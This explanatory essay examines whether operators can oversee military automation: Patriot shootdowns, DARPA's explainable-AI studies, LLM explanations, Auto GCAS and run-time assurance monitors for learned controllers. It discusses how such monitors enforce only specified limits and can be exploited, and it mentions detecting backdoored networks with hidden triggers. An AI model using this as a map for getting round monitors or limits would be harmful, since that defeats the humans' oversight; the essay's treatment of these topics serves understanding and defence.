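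Hawley uses both theories, although Perrow's implies that the Army should use the automatic mode only where it can accept an occasional mistaken launch, while Weick and Sutcliffe's implies that better crews could make the mode much safer. The record since 2003 does not show which is right, because the Army never gave crews the training and stability that Weick and Sutcliffe's approach requires. The Army did loosen the coupling by making operators consent to each launch, which does not depend on anyone staying alert for hours. However, this takes time that crews cannot spare in a heavy missile attack.

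### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Friendly fire has brought down American aircraft again in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. On 2 March, three F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members ejected safely. Central Command first said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets (Associated Press, *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets*, 2026), so an error by a ground-based system such as Patriot seemed possible.

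The Wall Street Journal later reported that a Kuwaiti F-18 pilot had mistakenly launched three missiles at three U.S. F-15Es while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. Ryan wrote in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that investigators no longer regarded surface-based weapons as the main explanation, although officials had not confirmed this. In September the Congressional Research Service still listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

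On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, and a full investigation was still under way (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). None of these accounts mentions automation. If the early findings hold, aircraft fired the missiles in both incidents, so the incidents are poor evidence about automated ground-based air defence.

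## Do explanations help people judge a machine?

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications. Whether this makes a crew safer depends on which classifications they reject.

Suppose a machine makes 100 yes-or-no calls and gets five wrong. Its operator overrides ten calls, correcting four of the five mistakes but also reversing six correct calls. The machine alone would have got 95 calls right, but with the operator's overrides the total falls to 93.

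The operator caught four errors in ten picks, where ten calls picked at random would usually have included one error or none. He still lowered the score, because there were 95 right answers to spoil and only five errors to find. In general, an operator helps only if c × e is greater than s × (1 − e), where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that he catches, and s is the share of its right answers that he spoils. Here e is 0.05, c is 4/5 and s is 6/95, so he gains 0.04 and loses 0.06.

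The same skill would be very valuable with a less accurate machine. If the machine got 40 calls in 100 wrong, he would catch 32 of the errors and wrongly overturn about four correct calls, raising the score from 60 to 88. If the machine were right about 93 per cent of the time, he would introduce as many errors as he corrected.

An explanation is therefore useful only if it helps operators tell which of the machine's answers to override. If it just makes them more suspicious, they will override more of a good machine's correct answers, and if it just makes them more trusting, they will accept more of a bad machine's errors.

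Whether the operator is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, he corrects four of the machine's errors but spoils six of its right answers, so he is worth having if an uncorrected machine error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a spoiled right answer. Suppose the machine is identifying aircraft. If the four errors he corrects are airliners that it had called hostile, and the six attackers he lets through are small drones that hit an empty field, nobody would prefer the machine's score of 95. If the six are ballistic missiles aimed at a barracks, the machine alone is much better.

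### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA started its Explainable AI programme in May 2017, when the most successful AI systems were learned models with no rules to replay. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the two kinds of user the programme was meant to help. One was an intelligence analyst whose software searches large collections of video, images and text, and who has to decide which of its many recommendations are false alarms. The other was an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on missions, and who would read the explanations in a review after each mission to decide which tasks to give the vehicle next. Both would have more time than a Patriot crew, which had seconds to accept or reject a label.

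Eleven teams from universities and companies built the software. Five worked on the analyst's problem, three on the operator's and three on both. DARPA believed that the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain, so it funded a wide range of techniques.

Heat maps were the most familiar of these. The simplest way to make one is to cover part of a picture, run the network again and see how much its answer changes. If covering the wings of an aircraft greatly lowers the network's confidence that it is a fighter, the map colours the wings red. The user learns which part of the picture the answer depended on, but not why. The highlighted parts can also mislead. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, such methods often highlight inputs that have no statistical connection with the right answer but that the model needs to perform well. For example,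 a network might use the brightness of the sky to correct for glare, and the map would then colour the sky even though the sky alone does not help distinguish a fighter from an airliner.

Other teams used examples to explain a system's answers. Rutgers University, working with GE Healthcare, built a system for spotting a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. It shows the patient's scan next to scans from its training data, some with the condition and some without. An algorithm picks the scans most likely to help a radiologist understand why the system reached its answer.

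Some teams tried to build models that people could read. The University of California, Los Angeles, used models that break a scene into named parts and steps. Texas A&M trained a simple, readable model to imitate a complex one. But a simple model can copy most of a complex model's answers while reaching them in a different way, and its answers are most likely to differ on unusual cases.

The University of California, Berkeley, also let people correct its self-driving software. The software accepted advice as written rules, which added knowledge about the world that its training had missed.

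A separate team studied the psychology of explanation. It included William Clancey, who had found the gaps in MYCIN's explanations 35 years earlier. The other members were Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller, according to Clancey in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. The team expected good explanations to improve users' mental models, or their ideas of how the system works. Users would then perform better and trust the system when it deserved trust. The team's literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), notes that performance can have several dimensions. For example, a drone that explains itself may be slower, because it has to interact with its user, but more likely to succeed.

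The Naval Research Laboratory, as independent evaluator, helped design the tests. Each team was to compare people who used its system with full, partial or no explanations. A further group would use the best available system that could not produce explanations. That last comparison matters because a model built to be readable may be less accurate, and researchers would miss the loss if they only switched the explanations on and off.

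### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to slides by Matt Turek of DARPA. About 10,800 of them did the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make it worse. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. This is the most important claim for an operator, who mainly needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong. But Turek doesn't give the size of the effect, and other studies found the opposite.

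*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's suggestion, whether or not it was right, but did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. In the terms of the worked example, following the AI more often lowers both c and s. The score would rise with a very accurate machine and fall with a poor one, but the person would not have become a better judge in either case. The survey also covers an experiment with a real-time strategy game, where telling people why the AI had acted did not improve their results because they had no attention to spare.

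Many other studies measured only trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, cites some work in which explanations made people trust an AI's news recommendations more, and other work in which they made people more willing to share information. These results don't show whether the extra trust was justified.

The programme's own psychologists had warned about this. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), Mueller, Veinott and colleagues complain that developers often build software around an untested idea of what makes a good explanation, without then checking whether it helps users do anything. They add that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so more explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding. They count justified mistrust as a good outcome, because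 the user then knows which jobs not to give the machine.

They also suggest why results vary so much. Lamia Alam, a member of the team, ran experiments in which people used a simulated AI system for medical diagnosis. Explanations changed their trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Researchers who explain every decision and average the results could easily miss this effect. It might also reconcile Turek's summary with the less favourable studies, but only if users notice that the moment is critical.

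The Rutgers study of lung scans shows that passing one of the three tests of comprehension does not guarantee passing the others. Radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer, which is the first test, than at diagnosing a collapsed lung. A radiologist who knows what the algorithm will answer but is less sure whether the patient's lung has collapsed cannot tell whether to overrule it.

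Letting Berkeley's driving software take advice from people made the car safer and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. This is some evidence for Hawley's untested proposal to let Patriot crews change their system's rules, although a driver's advice about roads is easier to check than a crew's rule about enemy aircraft.

Several of the programme's clearest successes did not involve an operator. Berkeley turned an explanation method into software that can correct a network's answers. It compares the part of a picture behind a decision with the evidence that the network relied on in training, and can change the answer if the two do not fit. This raised accuracy at distinguishing similar aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding sabotaged networks, which give wrong answers when a hidden trigger appears in the picture. In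 September 2020 a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time.

DARPA meant explanations for end users, but developers looking for faults have benefited most, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that even they are not well served. Developers' greater benefit is less surprising given what they can do with an explanation. A developer can examine a heat map for an hour, run the network again on altered pictures and change the network if something is wrong. An operator usually has one picture, little time and a choice between yes and no.

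DARPA's scoring method also had a limit. Researchers can count good and bad overrides only if they know the right answer, and in some military decisions every option is bad. Turek's slides propose comparing a system's choices with those of a group of human decision-makers in the same scenarios. This would measure whether the system's choices match theirs, but not whether those choices are good.

### The Army's three levels

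The Army Research Laboratory was working on displays for a soldier who supervises several robots while doing other things. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out a model of what such a display should show. They adapted it from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which separates noticing what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The model has three levels:

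| Level | What the display shows | Example for a supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goals and proposed action | "Taking the north road to the village" |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it is working within | "Reported roadside bomb to the south; fuel for 20 miles" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain this is | "Arrival in 40 minutes; 80 per cent chance of success" |

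(The examples are invented.) MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW belong to level 2. Chen and colleagues thought a soldier in a hurry could sometimes skip that level and decide from the proposed action and its likely result.

They were unusually clear that transparency should help soldiers accept the machine's suggestions when it was right and override them when it was wrong. They did not expect it to raise trust, because a soldier who learns more about an unreliable machine should trust it less. They also listed an outcome that the yes-or-no example leaves out, in which the operator correctly rejects the machine's plan but replaces it with another bad one. They expected the extra information to give operators more to read, and hoped that having the machine calculate the chances of success would offset some of this work.

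Mercado and colleagues tested three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each level. In three of those eight, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the agent's first choice wrong.

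Performance and trust rose with each level of transparency. Participants did not take longer to respond, which had been a worry with fuller displays, and neither their own ratings nor the objective measures showed a heavier workload. These are the best results in the Army's research on the subject.

The kind of error the agent made probably helped, because the participants had information that the agent had not taken into account. If the display showed that the agent had chosen a route for its speed, and the commander wanted the vehicles to stay hidden, a participant could see what had gone wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information of its own, so a list of the computer's reasons would only have supported the wrong label.

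Other research on transparency is mostly favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, concludes that people perform better when a system gives reasons for its proposals, and that a well-designed display can do this without adding to their mental workload. But it found that the effects varied with the task, the type of system and the information displayed.

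### When more information led to complacency

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues ran a harder test at the same laboratory. Sixty participants each led a simulated convoy of three vehicles, two of them unmanned, through a city on three missions. They watched camera feeds for hostile people, read messages that arrived about every 30 seconds and answered questions from their commander. During each mission, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended six route changes, two of which were wrong. Before each wrong recommendation, a message from the commander had given the participant reason to reject it.

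The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. RoboLeader gave one group only its recommendation and another group the recommendation and the reason for it. The third group also saw how old the information behind the reason was, such as one, four or six hours.

| Average per participant | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
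| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Trust in RoboLeader (12 to 84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

Participants accepted almost two-thirds fewer wrong recommendations when they were given the reason. Adding the age of the information undid most of this improvement. A six-hour-old report of an ambush is weaker evidence than a new one, but nobody had told the participants how much weaker, and they had to work it out while doing several other jobs. Wright and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity encouraged complacency, and that designers should be careful about how much of a machine's reasoning they show.

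The participants who judged RoboLeader most accurately trusted it least and gave it the lowest score for ease of use. If the Army had chosen a display by asking soldiers which one they liked, it would probably have bought one of the two that worked less well. But Mercado's participants trusted the agent more as their performance improved. Trust can rise or fall as a display improves, so it is a poor substitute for counting correct decisions.

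The differences in how many wrong recommendations participants accepted are statistically significant. The differences in total correct decisions are weaker, and on that measure the group that saw the age of the information did not differ reliably from the group that saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues also ran a second experiment, in which participants could see reported dangers on both their own route and the alternative. RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency in that experiment, which makes sense because people who could compare the routes themselves had less need for the agent's account. Showing the age of the information still seemed to encourage complacency, since participants who saw it decided faster and did worse.

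The laboratory machines were also wrong far more often than a weapon that an army would put into service. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, and Mercado's agent in three missions out of eight. In Wright's first experiment, participants who saw the reason for a recommendation caught 81 per cent of the wrong ones and rejected 9 per cent of the right ones. Those who saw only the recommendation caught 46 per cent and rejected 7 per cent. If the same rates applied to the machine in the worked example, which is right 95 times in 100, both groups would make the right decision only between 90 and 91 times in 100. People would presumably override a reliable machine less often, so this calculation is not a forecast. But it shows that an explanation can look very helpful in a laboratory and add little to a good system in the field.

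### Language models that explain themselves

Large language models can explain any answer in fluent, ordinary English without extra software, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether such explanations help people decide when to accept the answer.

In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles, each a grid of abstract figures with one missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. The explanation was either a heat map or a written argument by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model.

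| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but the explanation only made them more confident. Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so participants would probably have done much better by always accepting its answer. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Explanations that raise confidence could therefore cause trouble later if that confidence carries over to cases where the person and the machine disagree.

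The second experiment compared different kinds of help on the same type of puzzle. A hundred people each attempted ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People working alone got 24.6 per cent right, while groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option made no significant difference to these scores. Participants who read the language model's explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of its errors, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw probabilities. That gap just missed statistical significance, with only 20 people in each group.

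The researchers then used a rule, instead of the participants' judgement, to decide when to accept the AI's answer. The rule accepted it whenever the AI gave its top option a much higher probability than the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have scored 69.5 per cent, better than any group of participants. Cohen and colleagues calculated the score afterwards from existing answers, so the rule still needs testing with new people. The rule is attractive for military use because nobody has to understand the machine, but it works only if the machine's probabilities are a good guide to its errors. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show the danger of relying on a system that is confident when it is wrong.

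In the third experiment, the tasks were logic questions from the American law school admission test. Again the AI, this time ChatGPT-5, was right on six questions out of ten. Each of 80 people saw its answers alone or with one kind of help:

| Help | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
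| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60 per cent. In the table, out of every 100 questions, people who saw only the AI's answer got wrong 22.5 of the 60 it had answered correctly and corrected 11 of its 40 errors. People who also read the model's explanations got 6.5 of the 60 wrong and corrected 19 errors. Two-thirds of their gain over the answer-only group came from keeping more of the AI's right answers, and one-third from correcting more of its errors. Even then, they failed to correct more than half of the errors.

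Explanations helped with logic and not with pictures, probably because a reader can check a written argument line by line against the question and spot a bad step. With a description of a visual pattern, the reader still has to see the pattern in the picture. The same difference would matter to an intelligence analyst. If a model flags a lorry as suspicious because it visited three named sites on one day, she can check the visits against the records. But an explanation that a shape in a satellite image looks like a missile launcher gives her nothing to check except the image itself.

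Earlier studies of language models fit this account. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on tools for checking such models, summarises research in which explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could verify made them rely less on the model when it was wrong and supported their reliance on it when it was right. Other techniques, such as highlighting the least certain words in its answers, made people less credulous but often slowed them down, and did not reliably teach them when to believe the model.

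### Cadets and the public

None of these language-model experiments involved a military task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with military users, but it tested advice instead of explanations. In May 2025, the researchers gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. Each cadet made an identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same experiment.

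The cadets were better calibrated than the public, less prone to accept bad advice from the algorithm or to reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and teaching about AI may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets the course director invited completed the survey, and those who volunteered may have been more careful than the rest. The cadets might also have taken a military scenario more seriously than civilians did.

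The typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes. A missile crew may spend months working with a system that is almost always right, which is a much harder test of judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

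## Can crews rely on a system they cannot follow?

An explanation helps only an operator who has the time and knowledge to judge it. Armed forces can instead limit what a machine may do, so the operator has to understand the limit but not the calculation behind each action. The clearest success so far is on the F-16 fighter, where software briefly takes control from the pilot to keep the jet from hitting the ground.

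### A pull-up at the last moment

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

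Pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they pass out, become disoriented or don't notice the danger. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to such crashes. Earlier systems only gave a warning, but an unconscious pilot cannot hear it and a disoriented one may respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

Auto GCAS combines the jet's satellite position with a digital map of the terrain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It keeps predicting whether the jet could still recover without entering a buffer zone above the ground. The software acts only when the jet has almost no room left. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and gives control back to the pilot.

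*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three rules that guided the designers of Auto GCAS, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and many probably would if it pulled up whenever there was some doubt.

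To find out when an automatic pull-up becomes a nuisance, test pilots flew towards terrain, recovered by hand when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety. The designers used the results to set a limit in seconds, whereas earlier projects had used height above the ground. Time is the better measure because a jet at 600 miles an hour covers 1,320 feet in a second and a half, and a jet at 300 covers half that. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that Auto GCAS acts when the pilot has 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground. Pilots told them that it never pulled up sooner than they would have.

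### Why pilots accepted it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it did not give false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work many times, and it flew the manoeuvre they had been trained to fly. Two arrows on the head-up display come together as a pull-up approaches, so the pilots could see the manoeuvre coming. Aircrew at the 1994 Cambridge workshop had asked for this, saying that an electronic crew member must never surprise them.

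Koltai and colleagues found that pilots had some trust in the system before they used it, because they respected the engineers who had built it. The system also met resistance, because some people in the Air Force believed that crashes weeded out weak pilots and because combat equipment usually got money before safety equipment. Its supporters therefore presented it as an improvement in both combat and safety.

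These pilots had a median of two and a half years' experience with Auto GCAS, and would naturally think better of it than pilots who had just found it installed. After the system entered service, Ho, Sadler and colleagues began interviewing F-16 pilots over a longer period (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017). In a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, those who thought the system more useful tended to use it more.

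Pilots can also trust a system too much. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who believed Auto GCAS would always save them might fly more aggressively, and that the arrows might help them do so by showing how close to the ground they could go. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly just as they had before.

JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that on 2 December 2026 Tal Galor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin had an interest in the count, since it helped develop the system and was announcing a sale, but many of these cases are easy to judge because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive. Other cases are less clear. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*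 describes three incidents involving another fighter, the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered on his or her own.

Auto GCAS reverses the arrangement that Bainbridge criticised. The pilot does the routine flying and the machine handles one kind of emergency, always in the same way.

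### A monitor for software that nobody understands

The same arrangement can supervise a learned model instead of a pilot. Engineers call it run-time assurance. A complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple monitor checks whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep it safe. If it will soon be too late for the manoeuvre to work, the monitor overrides the controller. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces the idea to Simplex, a design that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began working on in the 1990s and that the Air Force Research Laboratory later paid others to develop.

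Suppose a learned controller is flying a drone that must stay above 5,000 feet. The backup is a pull-up that takes half a second to begin and then reduces the rate of descent by 100 feet per second every second. A drone descending at *v* feet per second loses 0.5*v* feet before the pull-up begins and *v*²/200 feet during it. The monitor therefore has to take over at a height that depends on the rate of descent:

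| Descent (feet per second) | Lost before the pull-up (feet) | Lost during it (feet) | Monitor takes over at (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 5,100 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 5,300 |
| 400 | 200 | 800 | 6,000 |

A drone at 5,900 feet descending at 200 feet per second is safe, so the monitor does not intervene. At the same height, a drone descending at 400 feet per second is still above the minimum altitude but can no longer avoid going below it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but cannot stop in time.

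The monitor uses only the drone's height and rate of descent, so it works the same way whatever the reason for the dive. Engineers can therefore retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again. An operator can also predict that the drone will stay above 5,000 feet, although nobody can predict what it will do above that height.

This guarantee depends on accurate figures for the pull-up. If a heavy load means that the drone can slow its descent by only 80 feet per second every second, a pull-up from 400 feet per second takes 1,000 feet instead of 800, and the drone goes 200 feet below the floor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee no longer holds if the real aircraft differs significantly from the engineers' model, and that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller.

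A monitor also needs working sensors and computers. Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026, before it had fitted Auto GCAS to its fleet, and legislators pressed the air force to install the system faster. The air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews, in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), that Auto GCAS takes its data from the jet's mission computer and so could not have acted if that computer had failed.

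### Pilots against the guardrail

In September 2024 the Air Force Test Pilot School tested a run-time assurance system called Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that machine-learning agents had already flown. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a boundary on the map.

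Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup's and gives the backup more weight as the limit gets closer. For example, the pilot might command 0 g, to push the nose down, while the backup commands 2 g. If the backup has 30 per cent of the control, the aircraft gets 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 g. At the limit, the backup has all of the control.

The jet stayed between the floor and the ceiling, but it bounced gently while the pilot pushed against the floor, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup. The engineers could have reduced the bouncing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but they thought it more important that the pilot keep some. Guardrails also intervened quite far from the floor. It let the jet exceed its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the engineers' simplified model predicted.

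In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow to prevent this. A monitor enforces only the limits that somebody has specified, so it can keep an aircraft above its minimum altitude without preventing other dangers, such as a rapid loss of speed.

The results are good evidence that the method works on a real fighter, although Singletary runs a company that develops such software for sale. They are weaker evidence for learned controllers, because a neural network may make different mistakes from a pilot trying to break a known limit. Collisions are also only one part of the design problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that blended systems are hard to verify because control constantly passes between controllers, and prefers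 Simplex for aircraft and other machines with little spare computing power or time.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put learned agents into the X-62A partly to study whether pilots would trust them. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team flew 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). That averages almost 5,000 lines per flight, so what a safety pilot learned about the agents on one flight might not hold on the next.

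The team moved from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to head-on passes against a piloted F-16, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed, they were little more than a second apart. Neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports which of the AI's manoeuvres surprised the safety pilots. A record of those surprises would be better evidence of how well the pilots understood the AI than the fact that they never used the switch to disengage it.

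No formal method existed for verifying the agents, so the team trained them to obey safety rules and then tested whether they did. The rules covered collisions, the aircraft's limits and clear lines of fire. A monitor would block a violation regardless of what the agent had learned, but this training only makes violations less likely.

Other pilots helped to test trust more directly at the University of Iowa in an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. The AI chose the manoeuvres and a safety pilot carried them out, while sensors recorded the pilots' physical responses. *Automating Flight Control* reports that DARPA was interested in where pilots pointed their heads and in the distance covered between disengagements, a measure borrowed from self-driving cars. Measuring what pilots do is more useful than asking them how they feel. But a pilot may never take over because the agent is good or because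 they have stopped paying attention, and the distance between disengagements would be the same in both cases.

The programme also paid for part of an experiment reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026). Pilots did combat tasks during live manoeuvres while a simulated autonomous agent appeared to be flying. A system that helped them divide their attention between the agent and their other work improved their performance, raised their trust and reduced their workload. Whether the extra trust was justified depends on how good the agent was, yet DARPA's *ACE* lists both increasing and calibrating trust among the programme's aims.

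Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, doubted that human supervision would work in real combat. He told a conference in December 2023 that people could watch what the AI was doing, but that anyone who tried to intervene would lose, because even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. If he was right, a safety pilot's switch is useful in testing but not in combat, and people will have to set the AI's limits before the fight.

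The Air Force has since worked on both the AI agents and the limits placed on them. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI agent on the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights, using an operational sensor. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits their operators set.

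### Firing conditions set in advance

Navy crews have long set limits of this kind on Aegis. They can write conditions, which the Navy calls doctrine, into the system before a battle and switch them on separately or together. Kahn and colleagues describe three kinds that deal with radar contacts. One makes the system challenge the transponder of any aircraft in a chosen area. Another assigns each contact an identity based on its position, speed, course and reply. The third removes likely false contacts, such as echoes from bad weather, from the screen. The Auto-Special doctrine, under which the ship fires by itself, has its own conditions.

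To use invented figures, a crew might set the ship to fire automatically at any contact within ten miles, below 1,000 feet, closing at more than 500 knots and giving no friendly reply. The crew does not need to follow the radar's calculations to know that the ship will not fire automatically at an airliner at 12,000 feet. Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, was close to a single on/off setting.

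A crew that knows the conditions can also plan around them. A friendly jet with a dead transponder that flies low and fast towards the ship would meet all four conditions, so the crew can ask friendly pilots to stay high or approach more slowly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not plan this way because their computer's criteria were too broad.

Written conditions are harder to understand in combination. If one doctrine labels a contact hostile and another fires at hostile contacts, a mistake in the first will cause a launch by the second. The doctrine that clears false contacts could hide a real aircraft, and nobody can veto a decision about an aircraft that is not on the screen. If the radar gives the wrong height, the ship will apply a correct rule to an aircraft it was not meant to cover.

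### Decisions without a simple limit

Auto GCAS had advantages that few military systems share. Maps reliably show where the ground is, no pilot wants to hit it, and pulling up is almost always safe. An unnecessary pull-up wastes a few seconds. Testers could also see at once whether the software had worked, and the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure.

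A rule against shooting friendly aircraft is much harder to enforce, because the monitor would have to identify friendly aircraft, which the weapon's own software is already trying to do. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) raises the question of whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned model they supervise. They could in the paper's demonstration, where a learned model steered an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images and conventional software checked that it stayed on the tarmac. The edge of the tarmac is easy to define, and an aircraft about to leave it can stop.

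Weapons often have no safe backup. A battery that holds fire may spare an airliner or let a missile through, and the monitor cannot determine which without identifying the target. Commanders can still limit where a weapon may fire, for how long and how many times. These limits cap the damage from a mistake, but they don't make the weapon less likely to choose the wrong target within them. An enemy who works out the limits can exploit them, for example by flying just outside the area where the system may fire.

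DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with triage, in which medics with too many casualties decide whom to treat first. These decisions have no clear limit for a monitor to enforce, and experts can disagree about them. The programme tests whether people will delegate them to software matched to experts they trust. The idea is sensible, since people often delegate to colleagues whose judgement resembles their own without knowing how they think. But a match is a weaker safeguard than a limit, because software that makes the same choices as a trusted surgeon in 50 test cases may choose differently in the next one. A monitor could catch the difference only if it already had her answer.

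## Can testing replace understanding?

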